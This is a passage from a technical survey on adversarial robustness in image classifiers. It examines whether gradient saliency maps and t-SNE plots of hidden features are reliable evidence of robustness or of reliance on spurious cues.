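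Several other methods also leaked on BlockMNIST, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and occlusion, which covers small patches and records the change in the score. The occlusion result complicates the claim that standard networks ignore the decoy, because covering part of it apparently changes the score slightly, though almost never enough to change the answer. With robust networks, all these methods gave clean maps except layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet.

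Two networks can therefore have different maps even when they use the same evidence. In BlockMNIST, the standard and robust networks both classify by the digit, but anyone comparing their maps side by side would conclude that only the robust one does. The networks differ in how they would respond to faint strokes elsewhere. A standard network's messy map therefore has at least two possible explanations. It may accurately show reliance on patterns that people cannot see, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, or it may show places where the object could have been.

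Standard and robust networks sometimes do learn different features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* directly inspected which features of its synthetic data a small network still represented after training. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every setting, including two where the standard network kept every feature. A gradient map could not have established this difference, because leakage alone can make a standard network's map look busier than a robust one's.

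### Retraining on the brightest pixels

Ordinary photographs have no known right answer, so Shah and colleagues tested their assumption on them indirectly. Their DiffROAR score asks whether the pixels with the largest gradients are better clues to the class than the pixels with the smallest:

1. Train a network and compute its gradient map for every image.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top *k*% of each image's pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom *k*%. The remaining pixels become black.
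3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy on the bottom-*k* copy from the accuracy on the top-*k* copy.

The score is positive if the gradient ranks pixels well, and zero on average for a random ranking. Retraining avoids a weakness of the Deletion score, which depends on how a network responds to images unlike its training data.

Standard fully connected networks had positive scores on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but did no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST for most values of *k*. Standard ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever *k* was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less predictive than those with the smallest.

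Robust networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and larger training budgets gave higher scores. With 5% of the pixels kept, the top pixels of a robust SVHN network gave an accuracy roughly 40 percentage points higher than the bottom ones. Three further architectures on CIFAR-10, with 20% of pixels kept, gave the same picture:

| Network | Standard | Robust, ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | about −5 points | about 15 points |
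| Inception-v3 | about 2 points | about 15 points |
| VGG11 | about 1 point | about 15 points |

Changing the learning rate or other retraining settings made no real difference, nor did using the gradient of the loss instead of the class score. Accounting for the gradient's sign raised the scores of a standard ResNet-18, so its low scores came partly from using absolute values. The robust network still scored higher.

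Unlike BlockMNIST, DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the surviving pixels, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume it learns the same features as the original. A map that highlighted the object would score well even if the original network had relied on the background, as many of Moayeri and colleagues' robust networks partly did. The positions of the surviving pixels can also give away the answer. If a robust network's brightest pixels trace the outline of a dog, a new network could recognise the dog from that outline without using the pixels' colours. The negative scores for standard ResNets are harder to dismiss, because they show that brightness on those maps is a poor guide to where the useful information is.

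### Unknown spurious cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps would expose a network that relies on a cue like a hospital's mark on an X-ray. They planted such a cue, either a text tag, stripes or a blurred background, in the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dog breeds.

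They then checked that the cue had worked. If adding it moved more than 85% of other images into the chosen class, they counted the network as dependent on the cue. For comparison, they used networks they considered sound, in which adding any cue moved less than 10% of images into any class.

The table gives SSIM scores for the tag. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

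| Maps compared | Bone age, gradient | Bone age, guided backprop. | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, guided backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Sound network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Dependent against sound network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

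A highlighted tag is poor evidence that a network uses the tag. In the top row, maps of dependent networks highlight the tag, but maps of sound networks highlight it almost as much. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, maps of the network that ignored the tag even matched the tag-only map better than maps of the network that depended on it.

The bottom row shows results for a viewer who does not suspect a tag and looks only at untagged images. With guided backpropagation, the faulty network's maps look much like a sound network's. The low scores for plain gradients are weak evidence that this viewer would notice the fault, because the maps of two sound networks might differ as much, and a viewer with only one map has nothing to compare it with. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew to look for it.

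Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without any explanation, the median rating for a faulty network was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The maps made people slightly more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names in advance.

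*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a planted cue, using a score meant to be comparable across all types of explanation. It argues, more hopefully, that some methods may be able to reveal a cue the user does not know about.

Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks in the standard way. The BlockMNIST results give some reason to expect fewer false alarms from robust networks, whose maps left an irrelevant patch dark. But that patch was in every training image, so the robust networks had learned to ignore it, whereas the sound networks in the tag experiment had never seen a tag.

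## Whether a clear gradient map means a network is robust

Robust networks generally have clear gradient maps, but a network with clear maps could still be fragile if something other than robustness made them clear. This matters to anyone who wants to judge a network by its maps, which take one backward pass each, instead of attacking it thousands of times. Several groups have tested whether clear maps indicate robustness by training networks to have them and then attacking the networks. The networks usually became somewhat more robust, but the amount varied widely and a viewer could not have judged it from the maps. A simple method can also give a completely fragile network a perfect-looking map.

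### Clear maps from randomised smoothing

Adversarial training follows the input gradient, so it might clean up the gradient map merely as a side effect of the procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for the same effect in networks made robust by randomised smoothing. This method averages a network's output over noisy copies of the image:

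$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

Because the average changes slowly as the image changes, one can prove that the classifier's prediction stays the same within a certain ℓ2 distance of the image. At the time, nobody could prove this for large adversarially trained networks.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 and repeatedly altered photographs, up to an ℓ2 distance of 40, to raise the score of a chosen class. With a standard network, the photographs only became grainy. With the smoothed network, they took on recognisable features of the class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. More smoothing noise, which increases robustness but lowers accuracy, tended to produce one coherent object instead of scattered parts.

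The smoothed network's gradient was estimated by averaging the gradients of 20 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad does the same calculation and also makes standard networks' maps clearer, so some of the clarity probably comes from the averaging. But the smoothed classifier includes this averaging, so the clear gradient is a fair description of it. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a hidden gradient-alignment objective from the loss on noisy images, which gives a theoretical reason to expect this result.

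### Clear maps with little robustness

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. All four networks' gradients matched the image well, and large attacks on them made cats look like dogs and trucks look like cars. But their robustness was very different. Under a PGD attack of 8/255, the network trained at 1/255 was 4.53% accurate and the one trained at 8/255 was 47.37% accurate.

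This is a counterexample only to the stronger version of the claim. At a perturbation size of 4/255, four times the size used in its training, the weakly trained network still classified 34.33% of images correctly, compared with 0.01% for the standard network. Its clear map accompanied some robustness, with no loss of clean accuracy.

A network with weaker training can even have better maps. Aggarwal and colleagues used class activation maps to draw boxes around birds in photographs, then compared them with boxes drawn by people. The standard network located 60.37% of the birds. The network with the smallest training budget located 77.93%, and one with four times that budget located 69.93%.

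### Copying a robust network's maps

The most direct test is to train for the map itself. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, added two terms to the usual classification loss:

$$L(x,y)\;-\;\lambda_d\cos\big(\nabla_x f_y(x),\,I(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda_m\,\lVert\nabla_x f_y(x)\rVert$$

Here $f_y$ is the score of the correct class and $I(x)$ is a target map. The cosine term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the last term penalises large gradients. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with every value within one standard deviation of the map's mean set to zero. The new network was trained without adversarial examples.

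The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. The "size penalty" row is for a network trained only to have small gradients for all classes. For the "scrambled" row, the researchers randomly shuffled the pixels of each target map.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2, 80/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Size penalty | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
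| Scrambled robust maps | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Standard network's maps | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Robust network's maps | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 80/255 | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

Much of the gain comes from making gradients small. At 4/255, scrambled maps, which contained no picture, gave about 62% of the improvement that intact ones did. At 8/255 they gave only 13%, so the pattern in the map seems to matter a lot at the larger budget. A further experiment on MNIST supports this. As the researchers scrambled more of each target map, the gradients became smaller but robust accuracy fell, whereas one would expect it to rise if only gradient size mattered.

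The maps came from an adversarially trained network, and a second network that copies its gradients may inherit its robustness whether or not the maps look sensible to people. Noack and colleagues argue that copying cannot be the whole explanation, because SmoothGrad targets worked better than plain gradients from the same robust network (46.64% against 39.93% at 4/255). The result is suggestive, but a SmoothGrad map also contains information about how the robust network behaves on nearby images, which could make it a better target.

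The attacks were also fairly weak by later standards. They used 40 steps of PGD, and the reported accuracies are averaged over three random restarts instead of counting an image as misclassified if any restart succeeded. The true robust accuracies are therefore probably somewhat lower.

### Targets that need no robust network

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) avoided the circularity by training a second network to distinguish gradient maps from real images, while the classifier learned to produce gradients that fooled the second network. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 0% to 98.1%, and clean accuracy was 98.8%. Such a small drop under such a large attack is a reason for suspicion. PGD uses the gradient to search for errors, and this training reshapes the gradient, so PGD can miss nearby errors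 if the gradient doesn't point toward them.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, ran a much stronger test. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with several different losses that includes some needing no gradients. Their training loss rewards the gradient of every class score for pointing in a target direction, and puts no penalty on the gradient's size:

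$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

They tried four sources for the target *g*. In three of them, it is simply the difference between the current image and a representative of class *c*, which is one arbitrary training image, the average of all the class's images, or the most similar image in a sample from the class. The fourth source is a diffusion model, which estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more typical of a class. Subtracting the change that would make it more typical of images in general leaves the part specific to the class:

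$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x)$$

The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
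| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four targets produced real robustness without adversarial examples, and robustness increased with the weight on the alignment term. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets beat adversarial training, with 43.53% accuracy against 28.30% under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255. On CIFAR-100 they did worse than ℓ∞ adversarial training, with 8.24% against 14.63% at 8/255.

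It is less clear that the gradients helped because they looked right to people. Training them to match one photograph minus another gave 46.63% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, although the difference looks like two images overlaid and hardly explains a classification. If the gradient of a class score pointed exactly towards one fixed image from everywhere, the score could depend only on the distance to that image, and distance changes smoothly. Training towards such targets may therefore work mainly by making the scores smoother. The choice of target also matters, since the diffusion targets did better at similar clean accuracy, although the diffusion model may be giving the classifier information about images that it would not otherwise have.

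Ganz and colleagues also report an exception. Their vision transformers trained with the three simpler targets had better-aligned gradients than a standard transformer, but scored only 0.15% to 0.21% under the ℓ∞ attack and about 14% to 15% under the ℓ2 attack. With diffusion targets, the same architecture scored 22.1% and 61.02%, respectively.

Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, instead used ready-made maps as directions for altering the training images. Even hand-drawn boxes and outlines of the object improved robustness, and finer maps improved it more. Because the networks trained on altered images, the method is closer to a low-compute form of adversarial training than to a test of what a clear map implies.

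### Gradient size, which the picture hides

The size of the gradient, which scaled maps hide, is very informative about robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 3,892 for a standard Swin Transformer on ImageNet and 37 for an adversarially trained one.

They then trained such a transformer on clean images with a penalty on this norm, without specifying what the gradient should look like. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it scored 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training. Its maps still looked like the photographs. A clear map can therefore be a by-product of training for small gradients, which would explain why it so often accompanies robustness.

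The penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. In a ResNet-50 with the usual ReLU units, it sharply reduced clean accuracy and hardly improved robustness. When the same network used smooth units, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) argues more generally that penalising the gradient for a given class can leave a network exposed to non-robust features specific to that class.

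Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained networks to concentrate their gradients on the edges in an image, without penalising the size of the gradients, and robustness again improved significantly. They write that it is easy to tell a vulnerable network from a robust one just by looking at its gradients. This seems right for the networks they compared, which had either standard training or training meant to make them robust, but it does not follow for networks in general.

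### The same predictions with a different map

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the gradient of a raw class score can change arbitrarily while the network's predictions stay exactly the same. Classifiers normally turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Add the same function *g* of the image to every score $f_i$. Then

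$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

$$\nabla_x\big(f_i(x)+g(x)\big)=\nabla_x f_i(x)+\nabla_x g(x)$$

The first line shows that the probabilities do not change, and the second shows that every map gains an extra term, which can be anything. The earlier example in which a class activation map for "dog" highlighted the snow is a special case of this.

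One choice of *g* settles whether a clear map guarantees robustness. Take a standard network that fails under every attack and set

$$g(x)=\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2-\max_j f_j(x)$$

The winning class now has a score of ½‖x‖², whose gradient is *x*, so every photograph's gradient map is an exact copy of the photograph. The alignment measure of Etmann and colleagues, computed from the winning score, therefore takes its largest possible value. The network's predictions have not changed, so it is exactly as fragile as before.

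Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied this kind of shift to VGG19, an ImageNet network. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every class score. Grad-CAM maps made from the raw scores then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a football or a maze. Maps made from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the fault, because the loss does not depend on the added term.

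The shift *g* cancels in the difference between two class scores. It also leaves the class probabilities, and therefore their logarithms, unchanged for every image. The argument therefore applies to maps of raw scores, which are common, but not to the comparisons by Tsipras and colleagues, who plotted the gradient of the loss, or by Zhang and Zhu, who plotted the gradient of the log-probability. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods located the relevant region better with raw scores than with probabilities.

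We would not expect ordinary training to produce the doctored network above, so we still need to explain why raw-score maps show anything sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's scores also contain an implicit model of what images look like, and that the map is clear when this model is good. On CIFAR-100, training that improved the implicit model made the maps clearer, and training that worsened it made them noisier. They conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect, but did not test it. If they are right, a clear raw-score map may be evidence of how well a network models images. That is related to robustness, as the explanation based on off-manifold changes also suggests, but is not the same thing.

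A robust network could have a noisy loss gradient map, because a small change in the loss can greatly change its gradient. Suppose we add 0.001 × sin(10,000*x*) to a network's loss, where *x* is the value of one pixel. The loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 10. Adding a similar ripple for every pixel could make the map very noisy while leaving the network's answers almost the same. Very confident predictions cause a milder version of this problem, because the loss gradient is then close to zero and small irregularities can dominate it.

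### How far to trust a clear map

In practice, a noisy map is probably more informative about robustness than a clear one. Networks made robust by adversarial training, smoothing or gradient penalties have all tended to have clear maps, so a noisy map of the loss gradient is fairly good evidence that a network is fragile. A clear map suggests that the network is at least somewhat robust, provided that nobody trained or altered it to produce such a map, but gives little idea of how robust it is.

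A gradient map cannot show a network's robust accuracy, because that depends on the attack's norm and budget, and the map includes neither. The ResNet-18 that Ganz and colleagues trained with diffusion targets scored 55.39% under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5, 23.97% under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 and 1.92% at 16/255, yet its gradient maps were the same in all three cases. The maps describe the effect of tiny changes to each image, while an attack can change every pixel enough that the gradient becomes quite different.

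Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) warn in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that a gradient can look meaningful to a person without accurately describing what a network has learned. A misleading gradient can also cause attacks that follow it to fail, so it matters that AutoAttack includes methods that do not use gradients. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where it failed. Randomised smoothing can rule out a successful attack on a particular image, but only within the ℓ2 distance that the proof covers.

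## What two-dimensional plots of hidden features can and cannot show

Papers on robustness often include an embedding plot coloured by class. Researchers usually count compact, well-separated clusters in a defence's favour. The most common method, t-SNE, shows fairly well which images have similar hidden features. But it loses most of the information about how tight the clusters are and how far apart they lie, which researchers tend to judge from these plots.

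### Clusters offered as evidence for a defence

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a second network to tell the hidden features of attacked images from those of clean ones, while the classifier learned to make the two sets of features look alike. They then made t-SNE plots of CIFAR-10 test images for their own network, for a standard one, and for three with existing defences. The classes of attacked images overlapped heavily in the plots for the existing defences, but Hou and colleagues call the separation for their own network "almost perfect".

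Yet under the paper's PGD attack, this network classified only 71.59% of the images correctly. The plot alone cannot show whether it hides many of the errors or the hidden features are in fact separated and the final layer does not use the separation.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied encoders that turn photographs, sounds, thermal images and other inputs into one shared kind of hidden feature. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a small network on top of it with attacked inputs. On thermal images with two classes (person and background), the encoder's t-SNE plot showed the classes overlapping under attack. With the added network, the plot showed what they call "tighter, more robust clusters". They also measured the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features, a check that does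 not depend on the plot.

Their accuracy figures suggest that the tight clusters may show only that the added network recognises a particular attack, not that it resists attacks in general. With one training loss, the network was right on 74.5% of clean thermal images and 98.6% of attacked ones. No network can do better under a worst-case attack than on clean images, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The attacks were therefore not the worst case for the complete network, and Liao and colleagues may have aimed them at the original encoder. Those attacks had pushed 99.8% of the images into the wrong one of two classes, so the added network could have scored well just by learning to swap the labels of attacked images.

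Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, used t-SNE plots to find where in a network an attack takes effect. They ran t-SNE on clean and attacked images together for many layers of two undefended CIFAR-10 networks. They counted a clean image as overlapping with its attacked version if it lay closer to that version than to any clean image of another class. Almost every pair overlapped in the first layers, but almost none did by the last layer, where the attacked images had joined clusters of other classes.

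The overall trend is believable, since the attacks reduced both networks' accuracy to nearly zero. The details are less certain because the score uses distances in the plot. In one network, the score fell sharply at an early layer under ℓ∞ attacks, returned to nearly 1 a few layers later, then fell again and did not recover. The later layers may really have cancelled the change, or t-SNE may have arranged that one layer differently. Computing the same score from the full hidden features would show which explanation is right. Valentim and colleagues tested one trained copy of each architecture and no robust networks.

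In *MadNet*, Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019) were more cautious about the plots. Their defence also pushes the classes apart, and they show the result in t-SNE plots. But they warn that t-SNE "can often distort the overall relationships in high dimensions", so they also report the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters with the distance between their centres. Their full method had the best index. The index measures separation better than the plot does, but Rozenberg and colleagues argue that separation is only part of what makes a network robust.

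### How t-SNE places the points

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, analyse the method mathematically. t-SNE begins by turning distances between hidden features into probabilities. If image *i* has hidden features $x_i$, the probability that it would pick image *j* as its neighbour is

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\big(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

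The width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user chooses a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each image should have, and the program adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of that image's probabilities equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. Images in crowded regions therefore get smaller widths than isolated ones.

Since *i* may be a likelier neighbour for *j* than *j* is for *i*, t-SNE averages the two directions. With *n* images, the input affinity is

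$$P_{ij}=\frac{P_{j|i}+P_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The positions in the plot, $y_i$, have affinities of their own, which fall more slowly with distance:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE moves the points to make the two sets of affinities as similar as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

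Each term is weighted by the input affinity, so placing two true neighbours far apart increases the loss much more than placing two unrelated images close together. The loss has many local minima, and the program stops at one of them, so the result can depend on where the points started.

In an example with six images, three from each of two classes, the squared distance between hidden features is 1 for images of the same class and 4 for images of different classes. With $2\sigma_i^2=1$, the probabilities for each image are 0.465 for each of the other two in its class and 0.023 for each of the three in the other class. The perplexity is about 2.6.

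The affinity within a class is then $e^3$, or about 20, times the affinity between classes. The plot can match this ratio exactly by placing each class's three images on one spot, with the two spots about 4.4 units apart, since 1 + 4.4² is about 20. The loss is then zero, so the best t-SNE plot of these images is two dots, even though images of the same class are half as far apart as images of different classes.

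### Strong and weak clusters with the same plot

Adding 96 to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in the formula for $P_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $e^{-96}$, which cancels between the numerator and denominator. The affinities and the plot therefore stay the same.

But the clusters almost disappear. The silhouette score is one measure of their strength. For each image, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. It is 1 for perfect clusters and 0 when an image is equally close to its own cluster and the nearest other one.

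| | Original features | After adding 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a class | 1 | 97 |
| Squared distance between classes | 4 | 100 |
| Between-class distance ÷ within-class distance | 2 | 1.015 |
| Silhouette score of the features | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Silhouette score of the best t-SNE plot | 1 | 1 |

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction, however small, there is another dataset with that fraction of the original's average silhouette score and the same set of possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. They built such an "impostor" for a real set of genetic measurements from 2,638 cells, and its plot was hard to tell apart from the original's.

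Many researchers first simplify their data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. After PCA, the equality is no longer exact, but in experiments by Bergam and colleagues, datasets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots.

When a plot in a defence paper shows ten cleanly separated clusters, the hidden features of different classes may be far apart, or an image may be only 1.5% farther from other classes than from its own.

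### Unstable plots and hidden outliers

Conversely, nearly identical data can produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, and so had no structure. By changing the squared distances very slightly, they got t-SNE to draw several strikingly different plots. They prove that data arbitrarily close to this arrangement can produce every plot that t-SNE can produce.

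Distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal, which can make two-dimensional plots of the data unreliable. Features from the last hidden layer of a trained classifier are probably less affected than most data, because training separates the classes there. Training separates them less in early layers, so plots like those of Valentim and colleagues may be less reliable for those layers.

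Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, most points are closer to the average than to any other point, so the added point became their nearest neighbour. In a set of 2,225 news articles, adding 220 points designed to link different topics halved the plot's silhouette score. Attacked images whose features fall between classes might have a similar effect, though they weren't designed to.

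t-SNE also hides outliers. However remote a point is, its probabilities of picking the other points as neighbours still add up to 1, so the plot has to put it near something. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large t-SNE plot, the gap between one point and all the rest cannot be more than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice they rarely saw a gap of more than 0.2 diameters. They also plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else. An attack could therefore push an image's features far from anything the network normally produces, and the image might still appear at the edge of an ordinary cluster.

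### The case for t-SNE and UMAP

When strong clusters exist, t-SNE usually finds them. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved this for well-separated clusters by studying early optimisation, when the algorithm temporarily inflates the input affinities to pull neighbours together. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) extended the guarantee to a broad family of cluster shapes. They also gave theoretical evidence that t-SNE partly recovers clusters that are less well separated than the guarantee requires.

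These proofs are consistent with the impostor result. They show that strong clusters in the data produce clusters in the plot, while Bergam and colleagues show that clusters in the plot do not imply strong clusters in the data. A plot without clusters is therefore some evidence against strong ones, but it is not conclusive, because real data may not satisfy the proofs' conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang and colleagues that found well-clustered real datasets whose clusters t-SNE failed to show.

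Ignoring an added constant can be useful when every hidden feature contains a little independent noise. The noise raises all squared distances by about the same amount, and a method that ignores this increase can still show the underlying groups. In the worked example, each image's two nearest neighbours are its classmates before and after 96 is added. The plot correctly shows that there are two groups and which images belong to them, but not how distinct the groups are.

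Biologists have had much the same argument about plots of single-cell data. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data badly, and that the plots do more harm than good in exploratory work. They recommend methods designed around a specific hypothesis. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that this conclusion came from unsuitable measures of quality. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but they measure whether cells keep their neighbours and whether cell types stay together, and find that the plots contain real biological information.

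UMAP is the main alternative to t-SNE. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that linked ones attract and others repel. The tutorial *Current best practices in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* recommends it for exploration when there is no particular biological question, partly because it is fast. But it doesn't seem to avoid t-SNE's problems. In preliminary tests by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP produced similar-looking plots for the real cells and their impostor, though the clusters changed position. It was also unstable on nearly structureless data and tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, but a single added point affected it less than t-SNE.

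Both sides of the biologists' argument accept that distances in these plots are unreliable, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports the same consensus among visualisation researchers. It names t-SNE and UMAP as the most suitable methods for finding clusters, but warns against treating the distance between two clusters in a plot as their distance in the original data. Lause and colleagues' defence therefore supports using a plot in a robustness paper to see which classes are neighbours, but gives little support to claims that a network's clusters are tighter or farther apart.

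### Robust and standard networks side by side

Comparing a plot of a robust network with one of a standard network adds further problems, because the two plots come from separate runs. Rotating or mirroring a t-SNE plot leaves its loss unchanged, so it means nothing if a class appears at the top left of one plot and the bottom right of the other. Axis labels such as "TSNE1" and "TSNE2", which *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found in several papers, wrongly suggest that these positions are meaningful.

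t-SNE plots of different networks have no common scale. If one network's hidden features are ten times as large as another's but otherwise identical, every $\sigma_i$ is also ten times as large, and the plots are the same. Viewers also can't reliably compare the widths of clusters within a single plot. t-SNE uses a smaller $\sigma_i$ for images in crowded regions, so it tends to draw dense and loose clusters at similar sizes. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists this loss of density among the known faults of t-SNE and UMAP, along with exaggerated differences between clusters. A t-SNE plot is therefore particularly weak evidence for claims of "tighter clusters".

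The settings also matter, since t-SNE may show very different numbers of clusters at different perplexities, according to *Current best practices in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*. The same perplexity can also cover different shares of a class in two plots. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to roughly 50 neighbors per point, which is a twentieth of a class with 1,000 images and half of a class with 100.

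Repeating the run with new random seeds helps identify suspect clusters, which move or disappear, but a cluster that persists may still be an artefact. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) finds that on some datasets the clusters and outliers change from run to run, while on others the plots are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise.

Readers can also mistake differences in accuracy for differences in robustness. Networks learn to separate the classes in their last hidden layer, so how well clean images separate there largely reflects clean accuracy. A robust CIFAR-10 network with 87% clean accuracy will probably have messier clusters on clean images than a standard one with 95%, although it is far harder to fool.

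People who use these plots professionally find it hard to compare them. *A General Framework for Comparing Embedding Visualizations Across Class-Label Hierarchies* reports that several study participants worried that unknown differences in size between two datasets would distort their comparisons. Even with a tool that highlighted such differences, one participant said, "Groups do jump out; I'm just not sure how to interpret it." Researchers comparing two networks can at least avoid the size problem by using the same images for both.

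### Well-separated classes in fragile networks

Even if a plot showed the clusters accurately, the network could still be easy to fool, as the history of one defence shows. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that attacks succeed mainly because different classes lie close together in the hidden features. They trained networks to pull each class towards its own centre and push the centres apart, at several layers. Their opening figure plots last-layer features in two dimensions and shows an attacked image staying with its true class.

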